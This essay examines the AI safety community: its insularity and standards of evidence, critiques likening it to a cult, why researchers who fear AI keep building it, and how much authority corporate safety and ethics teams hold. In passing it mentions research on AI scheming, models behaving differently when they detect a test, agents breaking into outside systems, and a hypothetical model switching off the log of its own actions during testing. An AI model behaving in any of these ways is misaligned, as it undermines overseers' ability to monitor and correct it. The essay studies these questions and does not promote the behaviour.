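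The AI safety community has blurred edges, like most fields, but it also has recognisable funders, meeting places and habits. Calling it "one coherent community" overstates its unity. Some critics doubt that there is one community to study, and Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* goes too far in likening it to a lump of play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last.

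Ahmed also makes an important mistake about timing. Her 2023 essay describes the idea of safety behind that year's UK summit as looking to a future hundreds of years away. Longtermists do care about that future, but many safety researchers expect the danger within a decade or two, so they aren't putting their distant descendants ahead of people alive today. Transformer quotes one researcher on colleagues who might expect human-level AI within two years.

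The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors helped review one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix that they had wanted a "supportive" process because earlier reviewers elsewhere had objected to papers that named power as a problem. He may be right about those reviewers, but many people on LessWrong would make much the same complaint about machine learning conferences. If review by like-minded colleagues is a weakness on LessWrong, the special issue shares it.

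### Seventeen experts

Ahmed's essay a­ddresses whether the ideas behind AI safety could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other points of view. The best available check on this is the set of interviews in Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), although he didn't design them as one. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked 17 AI safety experts what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected.

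| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will broadly resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| A misaligned AI could take over, roughly as the usual story has it | 7 | 2 |
| Governments should regulate AI development | 7 | 2 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
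| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because McLean counted only people who raised a view or responded to it clearly. Someone missing from a row may have agreed, disagreed or talked about something else.

The respondents' answers are more informative than the counts. Alex Turner rejected the classic story in which an AI ruins the world by taking a request literally, because language models have turned out to be good at understanding what people mean. He thought a takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for it. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent. She worried more about extreme, irreversible inequality, which she put at about 5 per cent. She favoured open-source AI as a remedy, whereas another respondent considered the misuse of open-source models the greater threat. Gillian Hadfield feared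 something like a bank run, in which AI systems that don't follow social rules destroy people's trust in banks and courts. Ahmed had wondered whether accepting one part of the safety framework commits a person to all of it, but these three plainly accepted some parts and not others.

McLean acknowledges that his sample isn't representative. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and also because they were senior and easy to reach. Selecting for differing opinions makes any field look more divided than it is. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, although it is one of the oldest organisations in the field and many respondents criticised it. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

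That last bias limits the test most. The interviews are good evidence that safety researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would come about and what to do. They can't show whether the community shuts out people who think catastrophe is the wrong thing to worry about, because McLean didn't interview any of them. Ahmed was mainly concerned about those people, and about the money and attention that AI safety might take from problems such as discriminatory hiring software.

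### Why the community keeps to itself

The respondents were critical of their own community. Nine of the 17 thought it had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, particularly those of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Evan Hubinger partly defended this reliance, saying that researchers had no capable models to experiment on when they did much of that work. Eight respondents called the community too insular. Some thought it had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, or published too little where academics would check it. Others said that mathematicians and programmers ignored what social scientists know about norms, or that the jargon put outsiders off. Four said that too many members adopt the views of a few leading thinkers instead of working things out for themselves.

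People who run outreach for the field have noticed this last problem too. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes newcomers who skim the reading for a discussion group and come to believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some are convinced even though they notice that they're confused.

Holly Elmore told McLean that the insularity was deliberate, because members wanted to work only with people who thought as they did. A better reason is that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Hiring a friend of a friend also takes less checking than hiring a stranger, and a group that thinks faster AI progress is dangerous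 has reason to care what its recruits will do later. *casebash's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum, argues for more careful hiring, citing three people who left an organisation and took up work that casebash thought would speed up AI.

The drawback is that mistakes can spread unchecked. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their gestures. They note that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers. They want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also the community's best-known donor, so at least some of its money supports people who criticise how it is spent.

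### More money, from more places

The field has grown a great deal since Ahmed and her colleagues studied it. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data analysis on LessWrong, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began to pay for safety work. Investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups, and 2024 was a record year for new organisations. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a leading training programme for new researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. University departments that once regarded the subject as fringe now have more interested students than they need.

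The many new sources of money may bring in new ideas, but they don't always bring in new people. Donors close to effective altruism still fund MATS and similar programmes, and Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Paul Christiano, one of the thinkers McLean's respondents said others defer to, worked at OpenAI, founded a research centre, and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ahmed and her co-authors had predicted something like this, arguing that members' ideas would stay in circulation as they spread through industry, universities and policy.

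The field has also remained largely separate from AI ethics as it has grown. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers as a network and finds that researchers link mainly to others in their own field, with only fragile connections between the two fields.

### Writing the rules down

Safety researchers have mostly picked up their standards of proof from one another. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes explicit rules to replace these habits. He argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, even under conditions no one has tried. They can't test a system until it fails if the failure might kill everyone. A model might also behave well only because it has detected the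 test. The few failures therefore matter most, and a high average score is weak evidence that a system is safe.

Navaie's proposed code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish their failures along with their successes, and release code and data unless doing so would be dangerous. They would commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, in which an independent team tries to disprove the result. They would publish critiques beside the original paper and keep a running list of what they don't know. The code sets four levels of disclosure to deal with commercial secrets and hazardous information. He claims that following the code would let outsiders check the research behind a safety claim, not that it would make a model safe.

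His evidence that the field needs this is thin so far. In a pilot he coded ten alignment papers himself:

| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A serious discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Results for the worst case or under attack | 4 |
| Adequate release of materials | 1 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 |

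Navaie puts the most weight on his finding that none of the ten papers cited a replication, audit or outside attack on its own central claim. With so few papers, the true share could be as high as 28 per cent, which he considers low enough to show that the practice isn't common. But a paper with a new result can hardly cite such a check unless its authors arranged it before publication. He also has no comparison group from the rest of AI research, where by his own account independent replications are uncommon. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way. He concedes that a laboratory that was alone in adopting the code would take on burdens its rivals avoided, so funders or publishers may have to require it.

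### A cult?

Other critics think there is a more basic problem than research habits. In September 2026 the technology policy writer Nathalie Maréchal argued that a cult of AI has captured the industry. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes a belief that all-knowing machines will solve every human problem, that people will upload their minds and merge with the machines, and that posthumans will then replace our species. Maréchal draws on the acronym TESCREAL, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

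Her main targets are Elon Musk and other billionaires who want to build such machines as fast as possible. It seems odd to put them in the same cult as the AI safety community, which fears those machines. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that they belong together because AI safety and the leading AI companies grew out of the same circles and share the idea that superhuman AI will bring either utopia or extinction. That is a fair point about their origins, but wanting to build the machines is still very different in practice from wanting to stop them.

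The science writer Philip Ball makes a milder complaint in Prospect. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, hardly any journalists asked where the idea had come from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that enthusiasts and doomsayers both end up advertising the technology's power.

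People much closer to the field also compare it to religion. Naomi Saphra, who researches the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics used to be suspicious, as you would be of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Two of McLean's respondents disliked the community's jargon partly because it sounded cultish, and Turner complained of hero worship. The resemblance is real, since the community also has a prophecy of the end of the world and has members who live with, work with and date one another.

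But this community seems to publish dissent, which a cult would punish. McLean's respondents used their own names when they attacked its most famous thinkers. One of them, Adam Gleave, said the community had quite possibly been harmful for the world, and the safety organisation he founded, FAR.AI, put the interviews on its website. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their own limitations. The comparison with a cult describes some of the community's social life, which newcomers might want to know about, but we can learn very little about AI from it.

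### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Spencer, the hormone researcher at the Salk Institute, tested bombesin on cold rats because of a loose analogy, but his finding was sound. Some prominent researchers first came across the argument for AI risk in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and what they came to believe may also be true.

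The best reason to care where the community's beliefs came from is that most of us can't assess the arguments and have to rely on the people who make them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and then learns that the specialists believe it does. If specialists were four times as likely to believe this if it were true than if it were false, the reader should go up to about 31 per cent. But if people who find the arguments weak never become safety researchers, and those who join pick up the conclusion as part of their training, the specialists might be just as likely to believe it if it were false. In that case their agreement isn't evidence, and the figure should stay at 10 per cent. Deference also weakens the evidence, because a thousand people who took their view from three thinkers add little to what those three believe.

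But it should stay at 10 rather than fall, because showing that a belief came from an unreliable source removes a reason to hold it without giving any reason to think it false. Navaie starts from a related view in the theory of knowledge, that a belief counts as knowledge only if a reliable process produced it. On that view, a belief that an unreliable process produced isn't knowledge, but it can still be true.

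The strongest counterargument is that the safety community's arguments are public, so critics can answer them instead of explaining why people believe them. Some people who find them persuasive also came from outside the community's forums. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, and he has called an estimate above 10 per cent for human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". Any group's views can also be explained by its background and interests. AI ethics has its own conferences and funders, and it too attracts people who already agree with its starting points. AI executives who dismiss the danger have billions of dollars at stake. A reader who discounted all these groups' views equally would still have to judge the arguments themselves.

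The origin of a claim should count for more when there's no other way to check it. Nobody needed to trust Spencer, because anyone with bombesin, a rat and a cold room could repeat the experiment. Some of the community's claims can now be checked too. Experimenters can test whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, and agents did break into outside systems in 2026, regardless of who first predicted it. No experiment can test the risk of human extinction. Estimates such as Hinton's or Coxon's rest on a long chain of judgement, so it makes sense to ask who taught whom, who funded the work, and who left the field because the arguments didn't convince them. Neither Ahmed's documents nor McLean's interviews include people who left for that reason.

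## Why do people who fear AI go on building it?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly said Coxon was right but kept his own job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger putting the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade and admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. The two men believed much the same thing about the danger, so fear alone can't explain who keeps building AI and who stops.

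### Asking the builders

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student in anthropology at Yale, has done fieldwork among machine-learning researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Encoding the Future* (Kaplan 2024), his grant summary, starts from two futures that people there talk about, one in which humanity flourishes because of AI and one in which AI destroys civilisation. He planned to follow these ideas through researchers' jobs and their lives outside work, using participant observation, interviews and media analysis. Emanuel Moss had already studied applied machine-learning researchers at work in *The Objective Function* (2022), but he wanted to know how the field gained enough authority to spread into medicine, commerce and criminal justice.

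Kaplan's main publication from the project so far is *Technics in the Dust*, an essay about Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert. He went in August 2024 after AI developers urged him to. The essay describes camps that build their own water systems and shelter, and compares the festival to a rehearsal for a new civilisation. Back in San Francisco, he heard similar ambitions from AI developers, who talked of reorganising society and the human species and wrote elaborate scenarios to think it through. Kaplan reports that the developers take such talk seriously, though outsiders often dismiss it as hype. His account is useful evidence that they mean what they say, but it doesn't explain why any of them stays in the job.

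Spencer Kaplan's dissertation may get closer to that. According to his NYU profile page, *Spencer Kaplan*, it examines a tension between what these people build and their habit of describing it as beyond comprehension and control. He follows how they use techniques from the human sciences and from managing workers to study and deploy AI systems. The ethnography is still in progress, and he plans to intern at Microsoft Research in summer 2026, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Spencer Kaplan*. After Coxon's resignation, the radio programme Marketplace called him because making sense of the industry felt like "decoding an unfamiliar civilization".

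Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, works faster. She goes to the industry's parties and conferences, and for one project she interviewed researchers from the frontier laboratories for an hour each. They were a mix of friends, acquaintances and strangers, and all spoke off the record. She told 80,000 Hours that she asked them what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades, and that almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. She also said that it isn't unusual for laboratory researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at about 10 per cent.

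Sun calls these conversations ethnographies, but her method differs from Kaplan's. A university ethnographer normally has to get approval from an ethics board, explain the study to participants and let them withdraw, whereas a journalist agrees terms for each conversation. Strictly, "off the record" means not for publication, but Sun repeats what people told her and withholds their names, so nobody else can question them. Neither method produces a random sample. Sun's friends may share her doubts, and Kaplan depends on who will let him spend time with them, though months with the same people give him more chance to notice who is missing from his sample.

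They also check claims differently. Sun's rule is to put a claim to every camp, including companies, academics, both political parties and independent experts. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarized this as meaning that a risk many of these camps accept is probably not hype. This is a sensible way to check claims about the world, but it helps little with claims about motive, because rival camps don't know why a particular researcher stays at a company. An ethnographer with access to the company can at least compare what a researcher says over lunch with what they do that afternoon.

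Anonymity does have an advantage. Dwarkesh Patel built *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI, from more than a hundred recorded conversations, many of them with the industry's leaders, and anyone can check the quotations. But his guests know that investors and rivals are listening, and *Between Hype and History*, a review in American Affairs, points out that the book leaves out sceptics such as Yann LeCun. According to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. If so, Sun's method suits this question better than Patel's.

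### "If I don't do it, they're going to do it"

The reasons Sun heard were mostly the promise of a better world, the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway, the hope of influencing it from inside, and money. A person can sincerely give a reason that did not influence what they did, as Spencer did with his bombesin test. To find out whether a reason influences what people do, we need to see how they act when it no longer applies.

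One version of the argument that someone else will build AI anyway is that if an employee quit, somebody equally good would take the job. But Sun mentions companies offering packages of $100 million to poach individual researchers, because so few people can do the work. If these researchers are that hard to replace, the industry would lose something if one of them left it, but not if they moved to a rival.

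The argument is stronger for a company, because its rivals would carry on without it. But it works only if dangerous AI would arrive about as soon without the company, under the control of less careful people, and if the company doesn't make its rivals hurry. That last condition is doubtful, because each company can cite the others as a reason to race, and the race can then continue even if none of them wants it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports Coxon's view that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps to justify pushing ahead.

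Someone who builds AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome an enforceable agreement for everyone to slow down, and should slow down if the rival drops out. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wasn't going to have one, Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They may well have started out of fear of Germany, but by the time he left, the war with Japan, or the work itself, was enough to keep them there.

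Even if the argument is factually right, it may not settle what a person should do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. A simple count of consequences favours accepting, but Williams thought this count leaves out the important fact that George would be spending his life on a project he finds abhorrent.

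### Influence, benefits and money

Sun summarises the hope of influence from inside as "At least if I was involved, I could help make it go better", and she thinks Anthropic's existence is a bet on the same idea. If this hope is what motivates people, we would expect them to look for jobs in which they can affect safety, and to accept lower pay to get them. We would also expect them to be able to name a decision that would have gone differently without them, and to say in advance what would make them leave. The hope looks more like a later justification if it comes from someone whose work only makes models more capable, or if every lost argument becomes a reason to stay for the next one.

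Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. But at both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, which mainly makes it more capable.

Sun's researchers expect enormous benefits from AI, including an end to disease, cheap goods, lives of leisure and even immortality. These are good reasons to build AI, but they aren't obviously reasons to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose that AI would end death as soon as it arrived, which is about the strongest case for haste. If we count only people now living, a year's delay would still be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A researcher who thinks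 another year of safety work would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 should want the delay. A healthy 30-year-old's chance of dying within a year is nearer 0.1 per cent, so most of the builders would lose even less by waiting.

We could ask people who cite AI's benefits as their reason for building it whether they would accept a delay that made it somewhat safer. Some might reasonably answer that a delay wouldn't make it safer. Anyone who thinks it would and still refuses has some motive besides the benefits.

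Money is a likely reason, and Sun found that fear itself can make people want it. Young workers in San Francisco half-joke about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no share in AI when machines do most of the work. Many of them told her they had looked for jobs at the laboratories specifically to avoid joining it. A friend of hers at Berkeley said that about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to graduate early for such jobs and had shaped their dissertations to get them. On this reasoning, people who expect more disruption from AI have a stronger reason to want equity in a company that is causing it.

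This is also the easiest reason to test, because pay leaves records. If equity keeps people in their jobs, more people should leave just after their shares vest, which is when they come to own them. People who have already made a fortune should also leave more readily than colleagues who haven't. Researchers could look for the first pattern in the employment dates that people post online.

Status is harder to judge because it depends on the audience. Sun says "doomer" is a damning label among start-up founders and investors, but much less so inside the laboratories, where admired scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have made technical safety work respectable. She worries more about independent journalists and policy researchers, who earn less and whose peers often mock them for taking extinction seriously. A graduate who fears AI but wants both respect and a salary therefore has good reason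 to choose a laboratory.

If status drives what people say about risk, their statements should change with their audience. Hubinger's haven't changed much. In a 2022 talk, before Claude existed, he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so. Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes the talk in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

### How many of them are afraid?

Many AI researchers aren't afraid of AI, or weren't until recently. In June 2021, Vael Gates was planning "an ethnography of AI researchers", according to Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021). The project became 86 video interviews in February and March 2022. Gates (2022) emailed people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and didn't mention risk in the email, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried. Most participants were men, and most were senior graduate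 students in the United States or Europe.

Gates asked interviewees when AI would be able to do a chief executive's job, whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether they would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Only about 39 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Many agreed that such systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, but fewer accepted the argument about shutdown, and some thought that human-level AI would never come. Gates, who thinks the risk is serious, often argued back. Arguing back brings out people's reasoning, but it may also push them towards the interviewer's view.

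Some of these researchers said that if the field were heading towards something dangerous, people would notice and stop. Four years later, laboratory staff told Sun that nobody could stop. These claims contradict each other, but people can use either one to justify continuing their work. Different people made them at different times, so perhaps nobody changed their mind. Still, the claims give some reason to suspect that people choose arguments that allow them to keep doing their jobs.

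Surveys cover more people in less depth. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer among 352 respondents was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. Grace's team ran a larger survey in late 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15 per cent of those invited. The median was again 5 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

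Respondents' estimates depended on how the question was worded. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The answers probably express a level of worry, and few people would plan their careers around an estimate that could double when the question is reworded.

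The survey is also limited by its low response rate. If 38 per cent of the 15 per cent who replied gave at least a 10 per cent chance, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6 to 91 per cent, though it is unlikely to be near either end. But most conference authors don't work at frontier laboratories, so the survey wouldn't have shown what staff there believe even if everyone had replied. Gates noticed in 2022 that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind already knew about alignment, while people at start-ups often didn't.

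A few builders hope that humans won't stay in charge, which most people would consider a catastrophe. Sun met prominent people in AI who held this hope, and others who were indifferent. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show after human-level AI. Sun stresses that this isn't a common view in the laboratories.

### What they did in 2026

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years in the industry, the last four months at Anthropic. He told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so a warning that hurt the AI companies would also cost him money. That makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing.

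Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what competitive pressure would lead to later. As Stanciuc notes, he didn't call either company's safety work fake. Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon could accept that Anthropic meant this and still call the company irresponsible, because he objected to its being in the race at all.

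He left even though he also accepted that his leaving wouldn't slow the race and agreed with much of the argument that keeps other people in their jobs. He reached roughly the conclusion that Williams wanted to leave open for George. Few others have done so in public. Newton mentions another safety researcher at Anthropic who quit in February 2026 to study poetry, distressed by the pace of progress and the company's part in it. Resignations like these make news and decisions to stay usually don't, so we can learn little from a list of departures about how many people considered leaving.

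More than 1,100 employees made a smaller sacrifice by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on the speed of AI development. If people build AI only because their rivals would, they should want a common, slower pace, so the letter is some evidence that this is the real reason for many of them. It isn't strong evidence, because signing alongside a thousand colleagues carries little risk and doesn't require anyone to stop work. We would learn more by seeing how many of them objected or left if their own employer fought against a binding limit.

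### From staff beliefs to company conduct

Coxon, who has worked at both companies, wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well, but believe they have to get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. By his account, both companies were racing. If he is right, the large difference in what their staff believed had little effect on the most important thing the companies did. This is one man's impression, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

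Sun thinks personal beliefs matter a great deal, because so few people decide what frontier AI will be. Her examples include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has refused to sell to Chinese companies although the market would reward such sales, and Luke Nosek, an investor who put millions into the young DeepMind because he believed in human-level AI when other investors thought the idea was crazy. In both cases a person with authority could act on a belief, and the organisation could afford it. But Sun chose these examples to make her point, and it would be easy to list as many beliefs that came to nothing.

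Knowing what a company's leaders believe helps to predict how it will compete, such as which customers it turns away or how much safety research it funds. It doesn't help much to predict whether the company will stop competing, because a leader who fears the technology can still conclude that the company must stay ahead. The beliefs of ordinary staff are even less useful for prediction because managers can overrule them, as Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch.

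Resignations can also change a company without anybody changing their mind. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when the members who care most about an organisation's decline can easily leave, those who remain are less likely to protest. Suppose that 20 people in a team of 100 would object to a dangerous training run. If ten of them resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, only ten objectors remain. This is the best argument for staying, although staying helps only if the objectors eventually speak up. Hiring can have the opposite effect. Newton thinks Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent more often than it drives people out.

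Another estimate of the chance of extinction would therefore be less useful than it seems. Sun or Kaplan could learn more by asking each researcher what event would make them resign, recording the answer, and going back to them after the event had happened.

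## How much power do safety teams have?

Managers can overrule staff who fear the technology, so a safety team's beliefs matter less than its authority. The hardest test of that authority is whether the team can delay a launch that the rest of the company wants. Most of the evidence is about the ethics and "responsible AI" staff whom large technology companies began to hire in about 2018. They worked mainly on software that was biased or impossible to explain, and little on catastrophic risk. But like safety teams, they had to ask colleagues to slow down for the sake of people outside the company.

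Three interview studies describe their work. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. They call them "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, owning a problem means being responsible for it across the company. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

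For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore have missed the people with the most to tell, though it may also have attracted people with a grievance.

Nearly all of the ethics owners said their jobs existed because of outside pressure after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 American election. Some of Rakova's interviewees used such pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

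### Agreement without action

The ethics staff Ali interviewed mostly found product teams agreeable, but one recalled them answering, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Morgan, a former engineer (the study uses pseudonyms), said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that got in the way of a launch.

Part of the problem was the team's place in the company. Ethics owners disagreed about whether they should report to an executive who looks inward, such as the chief technical officer, or outward, such as the chief lawyer. A team outside the product group often hears about a product late. Ali's interviewees said that product teams tended to consult them after training a model, when changes were hardest to make, and that some never consulted them. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at big technology firms whether their company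 had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on Rakova's study and later ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, thinks people rarely discuss where such teams sit in a company. In the Hindustan Times interview *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, she says her team was an engineering unit inside the core product. She least likes a separate policy or research arm, because "You have to be invited to the product table." She is judging her own team here. Being close to the product gave it information and a say in decisions, but didn't stop Twitter from dissolving it after Elon Musk bought the company.

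Staff also thought their companies measured the wrong things. Rakova and colleagues found that employers most often judged the people they interviewed on work that brought in revenue, and preventing harm brings in none. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find such proof. NASA's managers put a similar burden of proof on the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing.

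When ethics staff recommended tests for fairness, engineers would ask what score they had to reach, 80 or 85 per cent, and often nobody could tell them. Safety teams at frontier laboratories may be better off in this respect, because a company's safety framework can set a pass mark before anyone knows the result. Metcalf and colleagues warn, however, that a checklist can make it seem that somebody has dealt with the problem. They compare this with Vaughan's account of NASA, but note that NASA at least had a clear list of unacceptable losses, which technology companies lacked.

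Many ethics staff coped by presenting their work as a way to improve the product. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead told them she was there to help them make something better. This can work well when a fault would also annoy customers, but it works badly for catastrophic risk, since a model that customers love could still help someone make a weapon.

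The last difficulty was that employees had personal reasons to avoid delays. A product manager who misses a launch date may miss a promotion, whereas the people spared harm by the delay never find out. Those who asked for delays also took a risk. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that he would have to either tell colleagues to pull a product just before launch or become a whistleblower without any protection. Several interviewees thought that staff from marginalised groups ran a greater risk, and cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

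Frequent reorganisations made all of this worse. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. Staff with no formal authority depend on colleagues who know and trust them, so they can lose most of their influence when the company rearranges its teams.

### One launch, two teams

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. On 18 May its safety team finds that in three of 200 test runs the model switched off the log of its own actions. The team doesn't know why and wants four weeks to find out.

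If the team can only advise, it takes the finding to the product manager in charge of the launch. She asks whether this would ever happen with real customers, but the team needs the four weeks to find out. Even the failure rate is uncertain, since three failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 4 per cent. The product manager has a launch date to meet, so the company releases the model on 1 June and mentions the finding in its safety report, without anyone having lied or broken a rule.

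If the safety team has a veto, the company can't release the model until the team agrees. The product manager has to show that the model is safe enough, or persuade the chief executive to overrule the team. She also has a good reason to involve the team earlier next time. When the evidence is uncertain, a company whose safety team has a veto tends to wait, whereas it would tend to launch on the same evidence if the team had none.

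The strength of a veto depends on the position of the person who holds it. If the head of a safety team blocks a launch over a fault that turns out to be trivial, they will find it harder to block the next one. A chief executive who appoints that person and sets the team's budget may never need to overrule a veto. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at which several groups called for a veto that nobody could overrule, available at many levels from individual employees to the board. A company would be hard to run if any employee could stop any product for good, but a veto that lapses whenever it becomes expensive is of little use.

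A safety team with a veto may still count only its employer's losses. Suppose the four-week delay would cost the company $40 million and remove a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Launching on time gives the company an expected loss of $20 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company does better by launching. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $200 million, so the launch should wait. A safety team that considered only the company's interests would approve the launch, whether or not it had a veto. The company would have more reason to wait if the law made it pay for more of the damage.

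### More posts, but the same complaint

Ethics work has become better established since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry staff published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2023 mostly found individual advocates who improvised. Later ones describe specialised jobs, routine testing and oversight boards, and some companies now check products against risk thresholds before launch.

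Companies give safety work a lower priority than the rest of AI development, according to more than 120 of the 161 studies. Leaders still resist staff proposals that would delay a launch. Many staff say that regulation, even if it is only expected, is a powerful argument for getting resources, because their companies already take legal risk seriously.

That large majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the studies rely on interviews, and people in almost any department will say that it needs more staff and attention. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI staff, though this would more likely lead them to understate the complaint than to exaggerate it. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so the literature is much more useful for identifying obstacles than for judging which remedies work.

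No published interview study seems to have examined how much power safety teams have at the frontier laboratories, though researchers can get interviews with people there. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with a group that included seven current and four former research scientists at frontier companies. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked about the automation of AI research, not about who could stop a launch.

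Company documents are a poor substitute for such interviews. One of the criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is whether a company has designated people who can challenge management about risk. The chip maker Nvidia scored 50 per cent on this for a passage about reviewing models and interviewing engineers. Those interviews may well reveal a danger, but they don't give anyone the authority to act on it.

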